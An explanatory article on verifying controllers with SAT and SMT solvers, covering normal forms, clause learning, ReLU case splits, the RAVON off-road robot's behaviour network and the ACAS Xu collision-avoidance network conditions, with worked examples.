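# Checking logical conditions on learned controllers with SAT and SMT solvers

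## Conditions, normal forms and the solvers that check them

A controller is a device or program that reads the state of a system and chooses an action. Examples include a thermostat, a car's cruise control and an aircraft's collision-avoidance computer. Engineers write some controllers line by line. Others contain a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets from examples. Both kinds usually have a few requirements that should hold for every input. For example, a car closing fast on the car in front should brake. Such a requirement becomes a condition once someone writes it as a logical formula over the controller's inputs, internal variables or outputs. A solver can then look for an input that violates the condition.

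A SAT (satisfiability) solver decides whether any assignment of values to a formula's true/false variables makes the formula true. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas that can also include statements about numbers or other data. Neither runs the controller on sample inputs, as a tester would. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes verification from testing by whether a mathematical proof supports the result. Verification in its strictest form uses such a proof to either affirm that a property holds or return a counterexample, while testing provides no proof but can handle larger networks.

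### The query

Suppose the controller of a car reads two numbers, the gap d to the car in front in metres and the closing speed v in metres per second. It computes a brake demand u and a throttle demand w:

u = 0.5v − 0.1d  
w = −u

A demand above zero switches the brake or the throttle on. The engineers want the brake on whenever the gap d is under 20 metres and the closing speed v is over 5 metres per second. To check this, they use the solver to search for a case where the condition fails. Their query uses "and" to join the controller's equations, the allowed inputs (for instance, d from 0 to 200 and v from −40 to 40) and the negated condition (d < 20 and v > 5 and u ≤ 0), where u is the brake demand.

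No numbers satisfy all of these constraints. When v is above 5, 0.5v is above 2.5, and when d is below 20, 0.1d is below 2, so u is above 0.5. The solver therefore returns "unsatisfiable", and the condition holds for every allowed input. If the engineers had required braking at distances below 30 metres instead, the solver would have returned "satisfiable" with a counterexample such as d = 29 and v = 5.5, for which u is −0.15 and the car gently accelerates.

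Solvers search for one assignment of values that makes a formula true, so to prove that a condition always holds, an engineer gives the solver the condition's negation. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the condition is proved. This works because a formula is true under every assignment exactly when its negation is true under none, a fact that Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, treats as the basis of the method. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) uses the same kind of query for trained networks, with the network's equations included in the formula. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false condition proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

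The proof about the car covers one pass through the controller and shows that the brake comes on. Whether the car stops in time also depends on the tyres, the road and the many decisions that follow. A check of a single pass is open-loop, while a closed-loop check covers the controller together with the system it steers over time. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) state plainly in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that open-loop analysis alone cannot establish the safety of the whole system. In their method, a separate proof about the physics supplies the condition to check. Without that proof, the open-loop result would not support any conclusion about the whole journey.

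### Two normal forms

The statement d < 20 is an atom, a basic statement that is true or false once its variables have values. It helps to name four atoms: NEAR for d < 20, FAST for v > 5, BRAKE for u > 0 and THROTTLE for w > 0. A literal is an atom or its negation, and a clause is a set of literals joined by "or". The braking rule "if NEAR and FAST then BRAKE" is a single clause, because an "if" statement fails only when its premise is true and its conclusion false:

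not NEAR or not FAST or BRAKE

Now add the rule that brake and throttle are never on together. The condition becomes

(not NEAR or not FAST or BRAKE) and (not BRAKE or not THROTTLE)

which is in conjunctive normal form, or CNF: clauses joined by "and". Disjunctive normal form, or DNF, turns the arrangement inside out. It consists of alternatives joined by "or", each a set of literals joined by "and". To get from CNF to DNF one picks a literal from each clause, in every possible way. Three picks times two give six alternatives for the car. One of them, BRAKE and not BRAKE, contradicts itself and drops out, which leaves

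(not NEAR and not BRAKE) or (not NEAR and not THROTTLE) or (not FAST and not BRAKE) or (not FAST and not THROTTLE) or (BRAKE and not THROTTLE)

The CNF version reads as a list of rules, all in force at once. The DNF version reads as a list of permitted situations.

Conversion to DNF picks one literal from each clause in every possible way, so a formula with n clauses of two literals each expands to 2^n alternatives. Twenty clauses give 1,048,576, and if the 40 atoms are independent, the DNF needs all of them. A solver can check the original 20 clauses easily. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026), an evaluation of language models on satisfiability problems, notes that algorithms settle formulas with two literals per clause in linear time, whereas formulas with three generally require the full capabilities of a modern solver. Checking the satisfiability of a DNF formula is trivial, since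 one alternative free of contradiction is enough, but the work lies in writing out the expansion.

Multiplying out a DNF into CNF is just as expensive. Twenty alternatives of two literals, (p1 and q1) or (p2 and q2) and so on, become 1,048,576 clauses. In this direction, though, there is a way round, Tseitin's transformation, which the Russian scientist Grigori Tseitin discovered in the 1960s. It gives each part of the formula a name. For each pair, p and q, it adds a new variable z and three clauses that make z true exactly when the pair is true:

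(not z or p) and (not z or q) and (z or not p or not q)

One more clause, z1 or z2 or … or z20, requires at least one pair to hold. This gives 61 clauses instead of a million, but adds 20 variables. Albarghouthi compares them to the temporary variables that a compiler creates when it breaks a long arithmetic expression into single steps. Because of the added variables, the new formula is not equivalent to the old one. But it is satisfiable exactly when the old one is, and removing the z's from any solution gives a solution to the old one, which is enough to answer a query.

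No comparable shortcut is known for converting CNF to a short DNF, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. A solver can quickly check whether a short DNF is satisfiable, so such a shortcut would give a fast way to decide the satisfiability of any CNF formula. That problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance and that finding one would also solve a very large family of other hard problems quickly.

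### What negation does to a condition

The query contains the condition's negation, so the form that matters to the solver is the form of the negation. Negating a formula swaps "and" with "or" and flips every literal. A condition in CNF therefore negates to DNF, and the two rules for the car turn into

(NEAR and FAST and not BRAKE) or (BRAKE and THROTTLE)

In words, the car fails to brake, or it presses both pedals at once. Each alternative can go to the solver as a separate query, with the same equations and allowed inputs. A condition with m clauses gives m queries, and it holds if all m are unsatisfiable. For the car, both queries are unsatisfiable, because the arithmetic above rules out a failure to brake, and u and w cannot both be positive when w = −u.

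A condition in DNF is much more awkward to negate. Teuber and colleagues have one for adaptive cruise control with three alternatives: the car brakes fully, or it applies zero relative acceleration and meets a certain constraint, or it picks any acceleration within its limits and meets another constraint. To break this condition, a controller must violate all three alternatives at once, and it can violate each in several ways. The negation is therefore in CNF, with one clause for each alternative. If each alternative had four atoms, the negation would have three clauses of four literals. A tool that accepts only literals joined by "and" would then need 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 queries, one for every way of picking a literal from each clause.

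Equalities increase the number of alternatives further, because negating an equality gives "not equal", which splits into "less than" or "greater than". Even if each of the two side constraints in the cruise-control condition were a single atom, the condition's negation would expand to 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 alternatives before that split and 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 after it.

Whether the formula has to be rewritten depends on the tool. A general SMT solver takes the three clauses as they stand. Verifiers that specialise in neural networks handle the network faster, but according to Teuber and colleagues, the available ones accept only "normalized" queries, in which the input constraints are joined by "and" to each other and to a DNF over the constraints that involve outputs. For one collision-avoidance network, careless rewriting can produce up to 39 trillion queries, compared with about 19,000 for careful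 rewriting.

### How a SAT solver searches

Modern SAT solvers descend from DPLL, a procedure from the early 1960s named after the initials of Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It works on CNF formulas and alternates between guessing and deducing. It deduces from unit clauses, in which one literal is unassigned and all the others are false. Every clause of a CNF formula must hold, so the unassigned literal must be true, and setting it may create more unit clauses. When no unit clauses remain, the solver picks an unassigned variable and guesses its value.

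In the late 1990s Marques-Silva and Sakallah, and separately Bayardo and Schrag, gave the procedure a memory. The result is conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, in which the solver records each dead end as a new clause. Three small clauses are enough to see it work:

(not a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

There is no unit clause, so the solver sets a to true as a guess. This leaves only b in (not a or b) and only c in (not a or c), so b and c must both be true. Then (not b or not c) is false, which is a conflict.

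Plain DPLL would undo the guess and try a = false. A CDCL solver first traces the conflict to its cause. It starts from the violated clause, (not b or not c), and replaces each deduced value with the reason for it. The value of c came from (not a or c), so the solver replaces "not c" with "not a" and gets (not a or not b). The value of b came from (not a or b), so the same step leaves just (not a). The solver adds this learned clause to the formula and undoes the decision. Since (not a) is a unit clause, a is false from then on. Only (not b or not c) is not yet satisfied. The solver decides that b is true, deduces that c is false, and returns "satisfiable" with the values a = false, b = true, c = false.

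If the formula also contained the clauses (a or b) and (a or not b), they would conflict when a is false, because the first would require b to be true and the second would require b to be false. The solver would have no decision left to undo, so it would return "unsatisfiable" instead.

*Dsat* (2026), a paper on a solver for discrete variables, states that a learned clause follows from the formula, so adding it never removes a solution. Learning clauses helps little with only three variables, but it can help much more if the solver guesses values for 20 unrelated variables before it reaches a. Plain DPLL may then run into the same conflict under each of the 1,048,576 settings of those variables. A solver that learns "not a" runs into the conflict only once and jumps back past all 20 guesses, because the learned clause mentions none of them.

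Today's solvers add many techniques to this core. *G-RRM* (2026) lists the main ones for Glucose 4.1 and CaDiCaL 3.0.0, two solvers in current use. Both keep scores that determine which variable to try next. They restart from time to time, clearing the current guesses but keeping the scores and the most active learned clauses. They also delete learned clauses of little use before these fill the memory. The worst-case running time is still exponential in the number of variables, but these techniques let solvers quickly handle many formulas from practice, which have repetitive structure.

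### Adding arithmetic

A SAT solver treats NEAR as a bare symbol and cannot use its definition, d < 20. An SMT solver adds a theory solver, a procedure that decides whether a set of literals about numbers is consistent. This combination is called DPLL(T), where T stands for "theory". The search treats every atom as a true/false variable and looks for an assignment that satisfies the clauses. The theory solver then checks whether actual numbers can realise that assignment. If they can, the query is satisfiable. If not, the solver adds a clause that rules out the conflicting combination and resumes the search.

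The car's two rules can go through this procedure as one query. Multiplied out into CNF, the negated condition is

(NEAR or BRAKE) and (NEAR or THROTTLE) and (FAST or BRAKE) and (FAST or THROTTLE) and (not BRAKE or THROTTLE)

and the controller's equations and input ranges stand beside it as facts. Say the search decides that BRAKE is true. The last clause forces THROTTLE, and with that all five clauses hold. The theory solver receives u > 0, w > 0 and w = −u, finds them inconsistent, and sends back the clause (not BRAKE or not THROTTLE). Deciding BRAKE now leads straight to a conflict, so the solver learns "not BRAKE". NEAR and FAST follow by deduction. The theory solver receives d < 20, v > 5, u ≤ 0 and u = 0.5v − 0.1d, which are inconsistent as well, and sends back (not NEAR or not FAST or BRAKE). There is no decision left to undo, and the query is unsatisfiable. The two clauses from the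 theory solver are the engineers' own two rules, this time derived from the controller's equations.

Albarghouthi explains that the search handles "or" and the theory solver handles "and". For linear inequalities, the theory solver is usually a version of the Simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig developed in 1947. It starts with every variable at zero and repairs one violated inequality at a time. Given x + y ≥ 0, −2x + y ≥ 2 and −10x + y ≥ −5, the starting values violate −2x + y ≥ 2, so the algorithm lowers x to −1. That violates x + y ≥ 0, so it raises y to 2/3 and changes x to −2/3 to preserve the earlier repair. All three inequalities then hold. If no variable can move in a direction that helps repair a violated inequality, the inequalities have no common solution. A rule about the order in which the algorithm considers variables guarantees that it terminates.

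### Neural networks and the two cases of a ReLU

A feedforward neural network, a common kind, consists of layers of nodes. As Huang and colleagues define it, each node after the input layer computes a weighted sum of the preceding layer's values and adds a constant called the bias. Nodes in the hidden layers then pass the result through an activation function. Training sets the weights and biases, so they are constants in a query. The difficulty comes from the activation function, since the weighted sums are linear equations like those of the hand-written car controller.

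A popular choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For input x and output y, a solver can take it as a choice of two cases:

(x ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (x ≥ 0 and y = x)

At x = 0 both cases apply and give the same output, so the overlap is harmless. A ReLU is in its inactive phase in the case with y = 0 and in its active phase in the case with y = x.

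Suppose a very small network replaces the brake formula of the car, with two ReLUs:

h1 = ReLU(v − 4)  
h2 = ReLU(d − 15)  
u = h1 − 0.1·h2

The query for the braking rule again contains d < 20, v > 5 and u ≤ 0, and the phases of h1 and h2 give four combinations. h1 is inactive only if v ≤ 4, which contradicts v > 5 and rules out two of them. If h1 is active and h2 is inactive, then u = v − 4, which is above 1. If both are active, then u = (v − 4) − 0.1(d − 15), which is above 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. No combination allows u ≤ 0, so this network also satisfies the braking rule.

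Once every phase is fixed, a ReLU network is a single linear function, which the theory solver can handle quickly. The difficulty is the number of combinations, up to 2^N for N ReLUs, which is more than a million billion for 50 of them. Many never need checking. In the example, the allowed values of v settled the phase of h1 in advance. Albarghouthi recommends looking for such ReLUs before the search starts, using methods that need little computation, or training the network to have many of them. Still, the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Duong and colleagues report that general SMT solvers do not scale to the formulas of large real-world networks. Their tool, NeuralSAT, applies clause learning to the phases.

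Which theory solver a query needs depends on its atoms. Four theories cover the controllers of interest, and their costs, as Albarghouthi gives them, differ widely:

- Linear real arithmetic has atoms such as x + 3y ≤ 10 and covers weighted sums and ReLUs. Without "or" it takes polynomial time, and with "or" it is NP-complete.
- Polynomial arithmetic also allows products of variables, such as the squared speed in a stopping distance. The best known algorithms are doubly exponential in the worst case.
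- Transcendental arithmetic adds functions such as exp, log and cos. No algorithm can decide every formula of this kind.
- Bit-vector theory treats numbers as strings of bits of fixed length, as a processor does. It is exact about the machine and in practice usually slower than linear real arithmetic.

People often use approximation to avoid theories that are slow to solve. The sigmoid, an activation function built from exp, rises steadily from 0 to 1, so a linear query can replace its curve with boxes. For example, one box allows any output between 0.5 and 0.74 when the input is between 0 and 1. An "unsatisfiable" answer still proves the condition, because the boxes contain the whole curve. A "satisfiable" answer may rely on an output that the sigmoid doesn't produce for that input, in which case the counterexample isn't real.

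Using real numbers instead of bit-vectors is also an approximation, but its errors are not always on the safe side. Networks run on finite-precision arithmetic, which rounds. Albarghouthi cites 2020 work by Jia and Rinard showing that a network proved robust in real arithmetic may not be robust once rounding is included.

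## A robot built from behaviours: conditions on hand-written internal variables

The controller of a behaviour-based robot is a network of small modules, called behaviours, each with one simple task, such as driving towards a goal, slowing down near an obstacle or stopping. The modules stimulate and inhibit one another, and together they determine the robot's motion without a central program that plans every movement. The design goes back to the roboticist Rodney Brooks and suits rough terrain, where nobody can list every situation in advance. However, it makes faults hard to find, because a missing connection between two modules can send the robot into an obstacle even if every module is correct on its own.

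A controller built from behaviours needs no learned part. Engineers choose its internal variables and know what each one means, so they can write conditions on them directly. Several groups of conditions exist for RAVON, a four-wheeled off-road vehicle from the University of Kaiserslautern. An early version of the vehicle weighed 400 kg and could drive at 3 metres per second.

### The signals inside a module

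Kiekbusch (2016), in *Analysis and Verification of Complex Robot Systems using Behaviour-Based Control*, describes each RAVON module by a few signals between 0 and 1. Stimulation, s, enables the module. Inhibition, i, disables it, and if several modules inhibit it at once, the strongest value counts. Together they determine the activation:

ι = s · (1 − i)

The activity, a, measures how much influence the module has on the rest of the network, and it must not exceed the activation. A module with full inhibition (i = 1) therefore has zero activity, whatever its sensor readings. A target rating measures how far the module is from its goal, but the safety conditions below do not use it.

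An earlier paper from 2007 gives a formula for the activity. In slightly different notation, Proetzsch, Berns and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Safety Behaviours of the Outdoor Robot RAVON*, define it as

a = q · s · (1 − i)

where q is the intended activity, which the module calculates from its sensor inputs alone. One RAVON module stops the vehicle when it leans too far to one side. Its q is 1 if the roll angle is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and the velocity it proposes is always zero.

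When several modules propose a velocity, a fusion module merges the proposals. In weighted fusion, each proposal counts in proportion to the activity behind it:

u = (a1·u1 + a2·u2 + …) / (a1 + a2 + …)

Solving for these products and quotients requires polynomial arithmetic, which takes a lot of computation. But if every signal is either 0 or 1, the activation is "stimulated and not inhibited", which a SAT solver can handle.

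### Three modules checked by hand

Take a robot with three modules, Drive, Slow and Stop. All have constant full stimulation, and every signal is 0 or 1. Slow reacts to obstacles within 5 metres and Stop to obstacles within 1 metre. Stop inhibits both other modules, and Slow inhibits Drive. With NEAR for an obstacle within 1 metre, WIDE for one within 5 metres, STOP and SLOW for the activity of those modules, and HELD for the inhibition of Drive, the wiring is:

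STOP exactly when NEAR  
SLOW exactly when WIDE and not STOP  
HELD exactly when STOP or SLOW

The engineers want two things: an obstacle nearby implies that Stop is active, and it implies that Drive is inhibited. Each is one clause:

(not NEAR or STOP) and (not NEAR or HELD)

The negation has two alternatives, (NEAR and not STOP) or (NEAR and not HELD). The first alternative contradicts the first line of the wiring. In the second, NEAR makes STOP true and STOP makes HELD true, which contradicts "not HELD". Both queries are unsatisfiable, so the network satisfies both conditions.

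Suppose a developer forgets the connection from Stop to Drive, so that the third line becomes "HELD exactly when SLOW". With an obstacle 3 metres away, the mistake has no visible effect, because Slow is active and inhibits Drive. At half a metre, Stop becomes active and inhibits Slow. Slow was the only module inhibiting Drive, so Drive becomes active again. Stop proposes a velocity of zero and Drive proposes v, both with activity 1, so a robot that uses weighted fusion approaches the obstacle at v/2.

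A solver finds this case because (NEAR and not HELD) is now satisfiable. A test at 3 metres would miss it. Checking only the first condition would also miss it, because Stop is active as required.

### RAVON's velocity control in Quartz

Proetzsch and colleagues took the part of RAVON's network that slows and stops the vehicle and rewrote it in Quartz, a programming language in which time advances in discrete steps. They checked it with the Averest verification framework, which ran Cadence SMV, a model checker that examines every state a system can reach. Cadence SMV stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, a compact graph form of true/false formulas, so the check used neither a SAT nor an SMT solver, though the conditions would suit either.

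In this part of the network, a velocity command v from the higher layers passes through a chain of three fusion modules. When a slow-down or stop module becomes active, it inhibits the fusion module above it and proposes a velocity of zero to the one below. Say its activity is a, and the upper fusion module would have activity 1 without the inhibition. The lower fusion module then computes

u = ((1 − a)·v + a·0) / ((1 − a) + a) = (1 − a)·v

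The output never exceeds v, equals v when a is 0, and is zero when a is 1. RAVON has two layers of this mechanism, with inputs from a camera, a laser scanner and inclination sensors. The team checked eight conditions on the whole arrangement, including these:

- The output velocity is never above the input velocity. This is a single atom.
- If both distance readings are large enough and both inclination angles small enough, the output equals the input. This is one clause with five literals, and it rules out slowing down for no reason.
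- If roll or pitch reaches its limit, or either distance sensor reports an obstacle within the stopping distance, the output is zero. This gives four clauses of two literals.
- If the input is at its maximum, the roll angle is in an intermediate range and the other readings are harmless, the output is below the maximum but above zero. This gives two clauses of seven literals.

An "if" condition also holds when its premise is never true, which would make the proof worthless. So for each such condition, the team also checked that the robot can reach a state where the premise is true.

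Model checkers based on these diagrams do not usually support floating-point numbers, so the Quartz program uses integers of a fixed width. With 3 bits per number there were 1,024 reachable states, and the check took 0.95 seconds on a Pentium IV. With 8 bits there were 33,554,432 states, and it took 8.85 seconds. The number of states grew about 33,000-fold but the run time grew only about ninefold, because the checker works on whole sets of states rather than one at a time.

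The check also settled whether to use maximum fusion, an option the team had considered in which only the most active module determines the output. With v = 2 metres per second and a slow-down activity of 0.4, weighted fusion gives 1.2 metres per second. Maximum fusion would leave the speed at 2, because the drive command has an activity of 0.6, and would drop it to zero once the slow-down activity passed 0.5. The model checker showed that some conditions fail under maximum fusion. Depending on the implementation, the vehicle either stopped abruptly without slowing down first or could receive an output velocity above the input.

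The team then generated C code from the verified program and used it in place of the original module. The conditions cover the velocity that this code commands, but not the closed-loop question of how far the vehicle still rolls on wet grass after the command drops to zero.

### The wiring of a larger network

By 2016 RAVON's network had more than 400 modules. Kiekbusch checked parts of it with Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. Each module becomes five small automata, one per signal, and each signal is 0 or 1. The model omits the calculations inside the modules. An ordinary module with activation 1 may become active or stay inactive, and Uppaal explores both possibilities. Modules that react to obstacles have additional automata for the sensor, the software that processes its data, and failures of either.

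One condition requires a slow-down module to be active whenever there is an obstacle in front. Uppaal first returned a counterexample in which the sensors fail. After the query was restricted to working sensors, the condition held for a group of three obstacle modules and one fusion module. That model had about 13,000 states, and the check took seconds and used about 40 MB of memory. On the surrounding group, which contains three such groups, the same query produced 876 million states, used more than 200 GB of memory and took 6.6 hours. Leaving out the automata for unused target ratings reduced the memory to about 60 GB.

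The model of the complete safety control for fast driving, which has 118 modules, did not fit in about 120 GB of memory. Kiekbusch therefore shrank the network before building the model. Slicing keeps only the modules that can influence those in the condition, which left 32. This was enough to find the counterexample in which all sensors fail, but memory ran out again when the query excluded the failure of one sensor. Abstraction replaces each group of modules with a single module whose activity is unconstrained. If the answer depends on that activity, the engineer unfolds the group and checks its contents separately.

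Kiekbusch worked down through the groups in this way and found that the slow-down module is always active for an obstacle in front if the 3D laser scanner and at least one of the programs that process its data are working. The slow-down groups for the left and right sides never become active for such obstacles, and one subgroup can never become active at all because its input is not connected. Kiekbusch does not call these results faults. The side groups may be intended to ignore obstacles in front, but the missing connection looks more like an oversight.

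The starting condition had a second half: with an obstacle in front, the module that passes on the original drive command must be inactive. Writing SLOWING and PASSING for the activity of the two modules, the negated condition is

(OBSTACLE and not SLOWING) or (OBSTACLE and PASSING)

The dissertation's query instead searches for OBSTACLE and not SLOWING and not PASSING. This covers only part of the first alternative and none of the second, so it misses every state in which the original drive command still gets through. This matters because the slow-down module is a fusion module that receives the drive command, and it could be active only because it passes that command on. Each later query concerns a single module and avoids the problem, but none covers the second half of the condition.

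### SMT solvers for behaviour-based robots

Kiekbusch notes that allowing values between 0 and 1 would make Uppaal's state space explode. An SMT solver can treat an activity of 0.4 as an ordinary number, without listing every possible value. Ropertz and Berns applied SMT to behaviour networks in 2014. According to Tang, Lyons and Arkin, in *Establishing Performance Guarantees for Behavior-Based Robot Missions Using an SMT Solver*, their method builds the model automatically and allows a fine-grained analysis.

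Tang and colleagues used dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear functions over the real numbers, to check whether a robot would complete its mission. The robot had to reach a point one metre away with a probability of at least 80% within ten time steps, despite errors in its movement and position readings. dReal found that, from a fixed starting point, the robot meets this requirement after eight steps. The query had 64 variables and 65 formulas and took 10 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for the team's earlier method, which calculates the probabilities forward from the start.

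The slower method has the advantage that the starting point can be a variable. For a square of possible starting points half a metre wide, dReal returned "satisfiable" after 180 seconds, with one starting point from which the robot succeeds in six steps. Other points in the square could still fail. To guarantee success from all of them, the solver would have to return "unsatisfiable" for a query with the negated requirement. Solving time also rises steeply with the length of the mission. In a timing test, the solver needed about 7 seconds for seven steps and 1,934 seconds for eleven.

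### A neural network in one module

Hand-written rules work well for roll angles and distances but are much harder to write for camera images. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a compromise between symbolic approaches, which are often more transparent and easier to verify, and learned ones, which usually scale better. Suppose a neural network now calculates the intended activity q of the Stop module, and the rest of the robot is unchanged.

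Engineers can encode the network itself in the query, as with the ACAS Xu aircraft networks in the next section. The answer then applies to that particular network, and a counterexample is an input on which it really fails, apart from rounding. However, the query is much larger, and engineers need a new proof whenever they retrain the network. The condition can also be hard to write. "Obstacle near" is just d < 1 if the network reads a distance d, but for a camera image it would have to be a formula over thousands of pixels that is true exactly when the image shows a nearby obstacle, and nobody knows how to write one.

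The alternative is to leave the network out and make q a free variable. Without further limits, the solver can set q to 0 in front of an obstacle, and the condition fails. The engineers therefore add a contract, a condition that the network must satisfy, such as "NEAR implies q ≥ 0.9". With full stimulation and no inhibition, Stop's activity is then at least 0.9, and the formula u = (1 − a)·v limits the speed to a tenth of v. This proves that a vehicle with RAVON's top speed of 3 metres per second moves at no more than 0.3 metres per second near an obstacle, but not that it stops. The solver would return q = 0.9 as a counterexample to stopping, even if the actual network always returns 1 for nearby obstacles.

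Using a contract loses precision, but it keeps the query small, and the proof holds for every network that satisfies the contract, including a retrained one. Engineers still have to justify the contract. They can encode the network and prove the contract separately, but this brings back the pixel problem. They can test the contract on many images, but this doesn't prove that it holds for other images. They can also check it while the robot runs, if another sensor measures the distance.

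How strong a contract has to be depends on which module contains the network. If the network replaces the calculations in Drive and Stop keeps its hand-written rule, v can be a free variable with no contract beyond being a finite number. Near an obstacle, Stop has activity 1, so u = (1 − 1)·v = 0 for every v. Kiekbusch's model treats ordinary modules in much the same way. Their activity is free except that it cannot exceed the activation, so the results about the wiring would still hold if a network replaced the calculations inside one of them. But the model assumes that obstacle modules react whenever their sensor chain reports an obstacle, and a learned obstacle module would need evidence that it does so.

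Behaviour trees are another common way to combine modules, and they raise the same choice. A leaf tests something or carries out an action, then returns success, failure or "still running". A sequence node runs its children in order until one fails, and a fallback node tries them in order until one does not fail. The three-module robot could have a fallback node with three options: test NEAR and then stop, test WIDE and then slow down, or drive.

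A solver that treats the leaves' reports as free variables finds a gap in this seemingly safe order of priority. If the stop action reports failure, perhaps because of low brake pressure, the fallback node tries slowing down, and if that fails too, the robot drives. A contract under which the stop action never reports failure would close the gap in the proof, but closing it on the robot requires either brakes that satisfy the contract or a different tree. If a neural network performs the NEAR test, its output becomes another free variable, and the tree's safety depends on the contract for that output.

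Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable while avoiding obstacles. Behaviour trees manage its plans, and neural networks label the parts of sonar images. Its engineers verified the networks and some aspects of the closed-loop system. They used simulation to validate their models, and calculations during the mission to account for uncertainty about the environment, including ocean currents. A structured safety argument divides the mission's main goal into parts that different methods can support.

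## The ACAS Xu aircraft networks: linear conditions on a trained controller

A collision-avoidance computer for aircraft takes distances, angles and speeds as inputs instead of camera images, so engineers can write conditions on those inputs as simple inequalities and include the whole network in the solver query. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this for an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Developers of neural-network verifiers still use the paper's ten conditions to test their tools.

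### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry TCAS, a warning system developed in response to midair collisions. For a newer system, ACAS X, developers use optimisation to calculate in advance which advisories best reduce the risk of collision without too many unnecessary alerts. For ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, the result is a table that maps sensor measurements to turn advisories. It takes up more than 2 GB of memory, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. The developers therefore trained neural networks to replace the table, first a single network and later, for faster lookup, an array of 45 that together need less than 3 MB.

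Seven quantities describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder. Two of them select the network: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, for which the developers chose nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. The other five are the network's inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, in radians from the aircraft's own heading, with positive angles to the left
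- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own, the aircraft's own speed in feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed in feet per second

The network computes five scores from these inputs, one for each possible advisory. The score c stands for "clear of conflict", meaning the aircraft can keep its course. wl and wr stand for weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and sl and sr for strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, 300 in total.

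Earlier certification work on the system included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give a wrong advisory for an input that lies between two tested points.

### Four conditions and their negations

The network chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so stating that an advisory is chosen takes four comparisons joined by "and", one for each other advisory, while stating that it is not chosen takes the four opposite comparisons joined by "or". The solver's query negates the condition being checked, so a condition that forbids an advisory gives a simpler query than one that requires it.

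Condition 3 forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The allowed inputs are

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 and −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 and ψ ≥ 3.10 and v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960

and for all of them the network must satisfy

c > wl or c > wr or c > sl or c > sr

The query keeps the input constraints and negates the second line:

c ≤ wl and c ≤ wr and c ≤ sl and c ≤ sr

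Everything in this query is joined by "and", so it has a single alternative. An open-loop condition like this one checks that the network doesn't give an absurd answer, but it doesn't show that the aircraft escapes. The two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second from at most 1,800 feet away, so they meet in less than a second, and a turn of 3 degrees per second would hardly change that.

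Condition 5 requires a particular advisory. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network must advise a strong right turn. The inputs are

250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400 and 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4 and −3.141592 ≤ ψ ≤ −3.136592 and 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400 and 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400

and the required output is

sr ≤ c and sr ≤ wl and sr ≤ wr and sr ≤ sl

Its negation has four alternatives:

c < sr or wl < sr or wr < sr or sl < sr

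Each of the four resulting queries asks whether one particular rival can beat the strong right turn.

Condition 7 forbids both strong turns when the vertical separation is large. It applies to the network for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and 100 seconds until the loss of separation. The distance can be anything up to 60,760 feet, both angles can take any value, v_own ranges from 100 to 1,200 and v_int from 0 to 1,200. A counterexample is an input for which either strong turn wins:

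(sl ≤ c and sl ≤ wl and sl ≤ wr and sl ≤ sr) or (sr ≤ c and sr ≤ wl and sr ≤ wr and sr ≤ sl)

This gives two queries, each needing only three comparisons. The comparisons between sl and sr are unnecessary, because if one strong turn scores better than the three milder advisories but worse than the other strong turn, the other strong turn has the best score and the other alternative holds. This condition has a short formula, but it was the hardest of the four to check because its inputs cover the network's whole range.

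Condition 6 has an "or" among its inputs. It requires "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far away and well off to the side or behind:

12000 ≤ ρ ≤ 62000 and (0.7 ≤ θ ≤ 3.141592 or −3.141592 ≤ θ ≤ −0.7)

The range of ψ is the same as in condition 5, and the speeds are those of condition 7. The intruder can be on either side, and any of four other scores could be lower than c, so the negation has 2 × 4 = 8 alternatives. In one of them, the intruder is on the left and wl < c. The "or" comes only from the way the network measures angles. On a scale from 0 to 2π, the same directions would form one interval, from 0.7 to about 5.58, and four queries would be enough.

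Every atom in these formulas compares an input with a constant or one score with another. Linear real arithmetic can therefore express both the conditions and the network's weighted sums, and only the ReLUs still need handling.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A network with one input and two ReLUs shows what the solver has to do with them:

h1 = ReLU(x)  
h2 = ReLU(−x)  
y = h1 + h2

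The input x lies between −1 and 1, and the condition is that y is at most 1. The query contains the three equations, the range of x and y > 1. The two ReLUs have four combinations of phases:

| h1 | h2 | Possible x | Value of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | only 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | x, so at most 1 |
| inactive | active | −1 to 0 | −x, so at most 1 |
| inactive | inactive | only 0 | 0 |

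No combination allows y > 1. The query is unsatisfiable and the condition holds.

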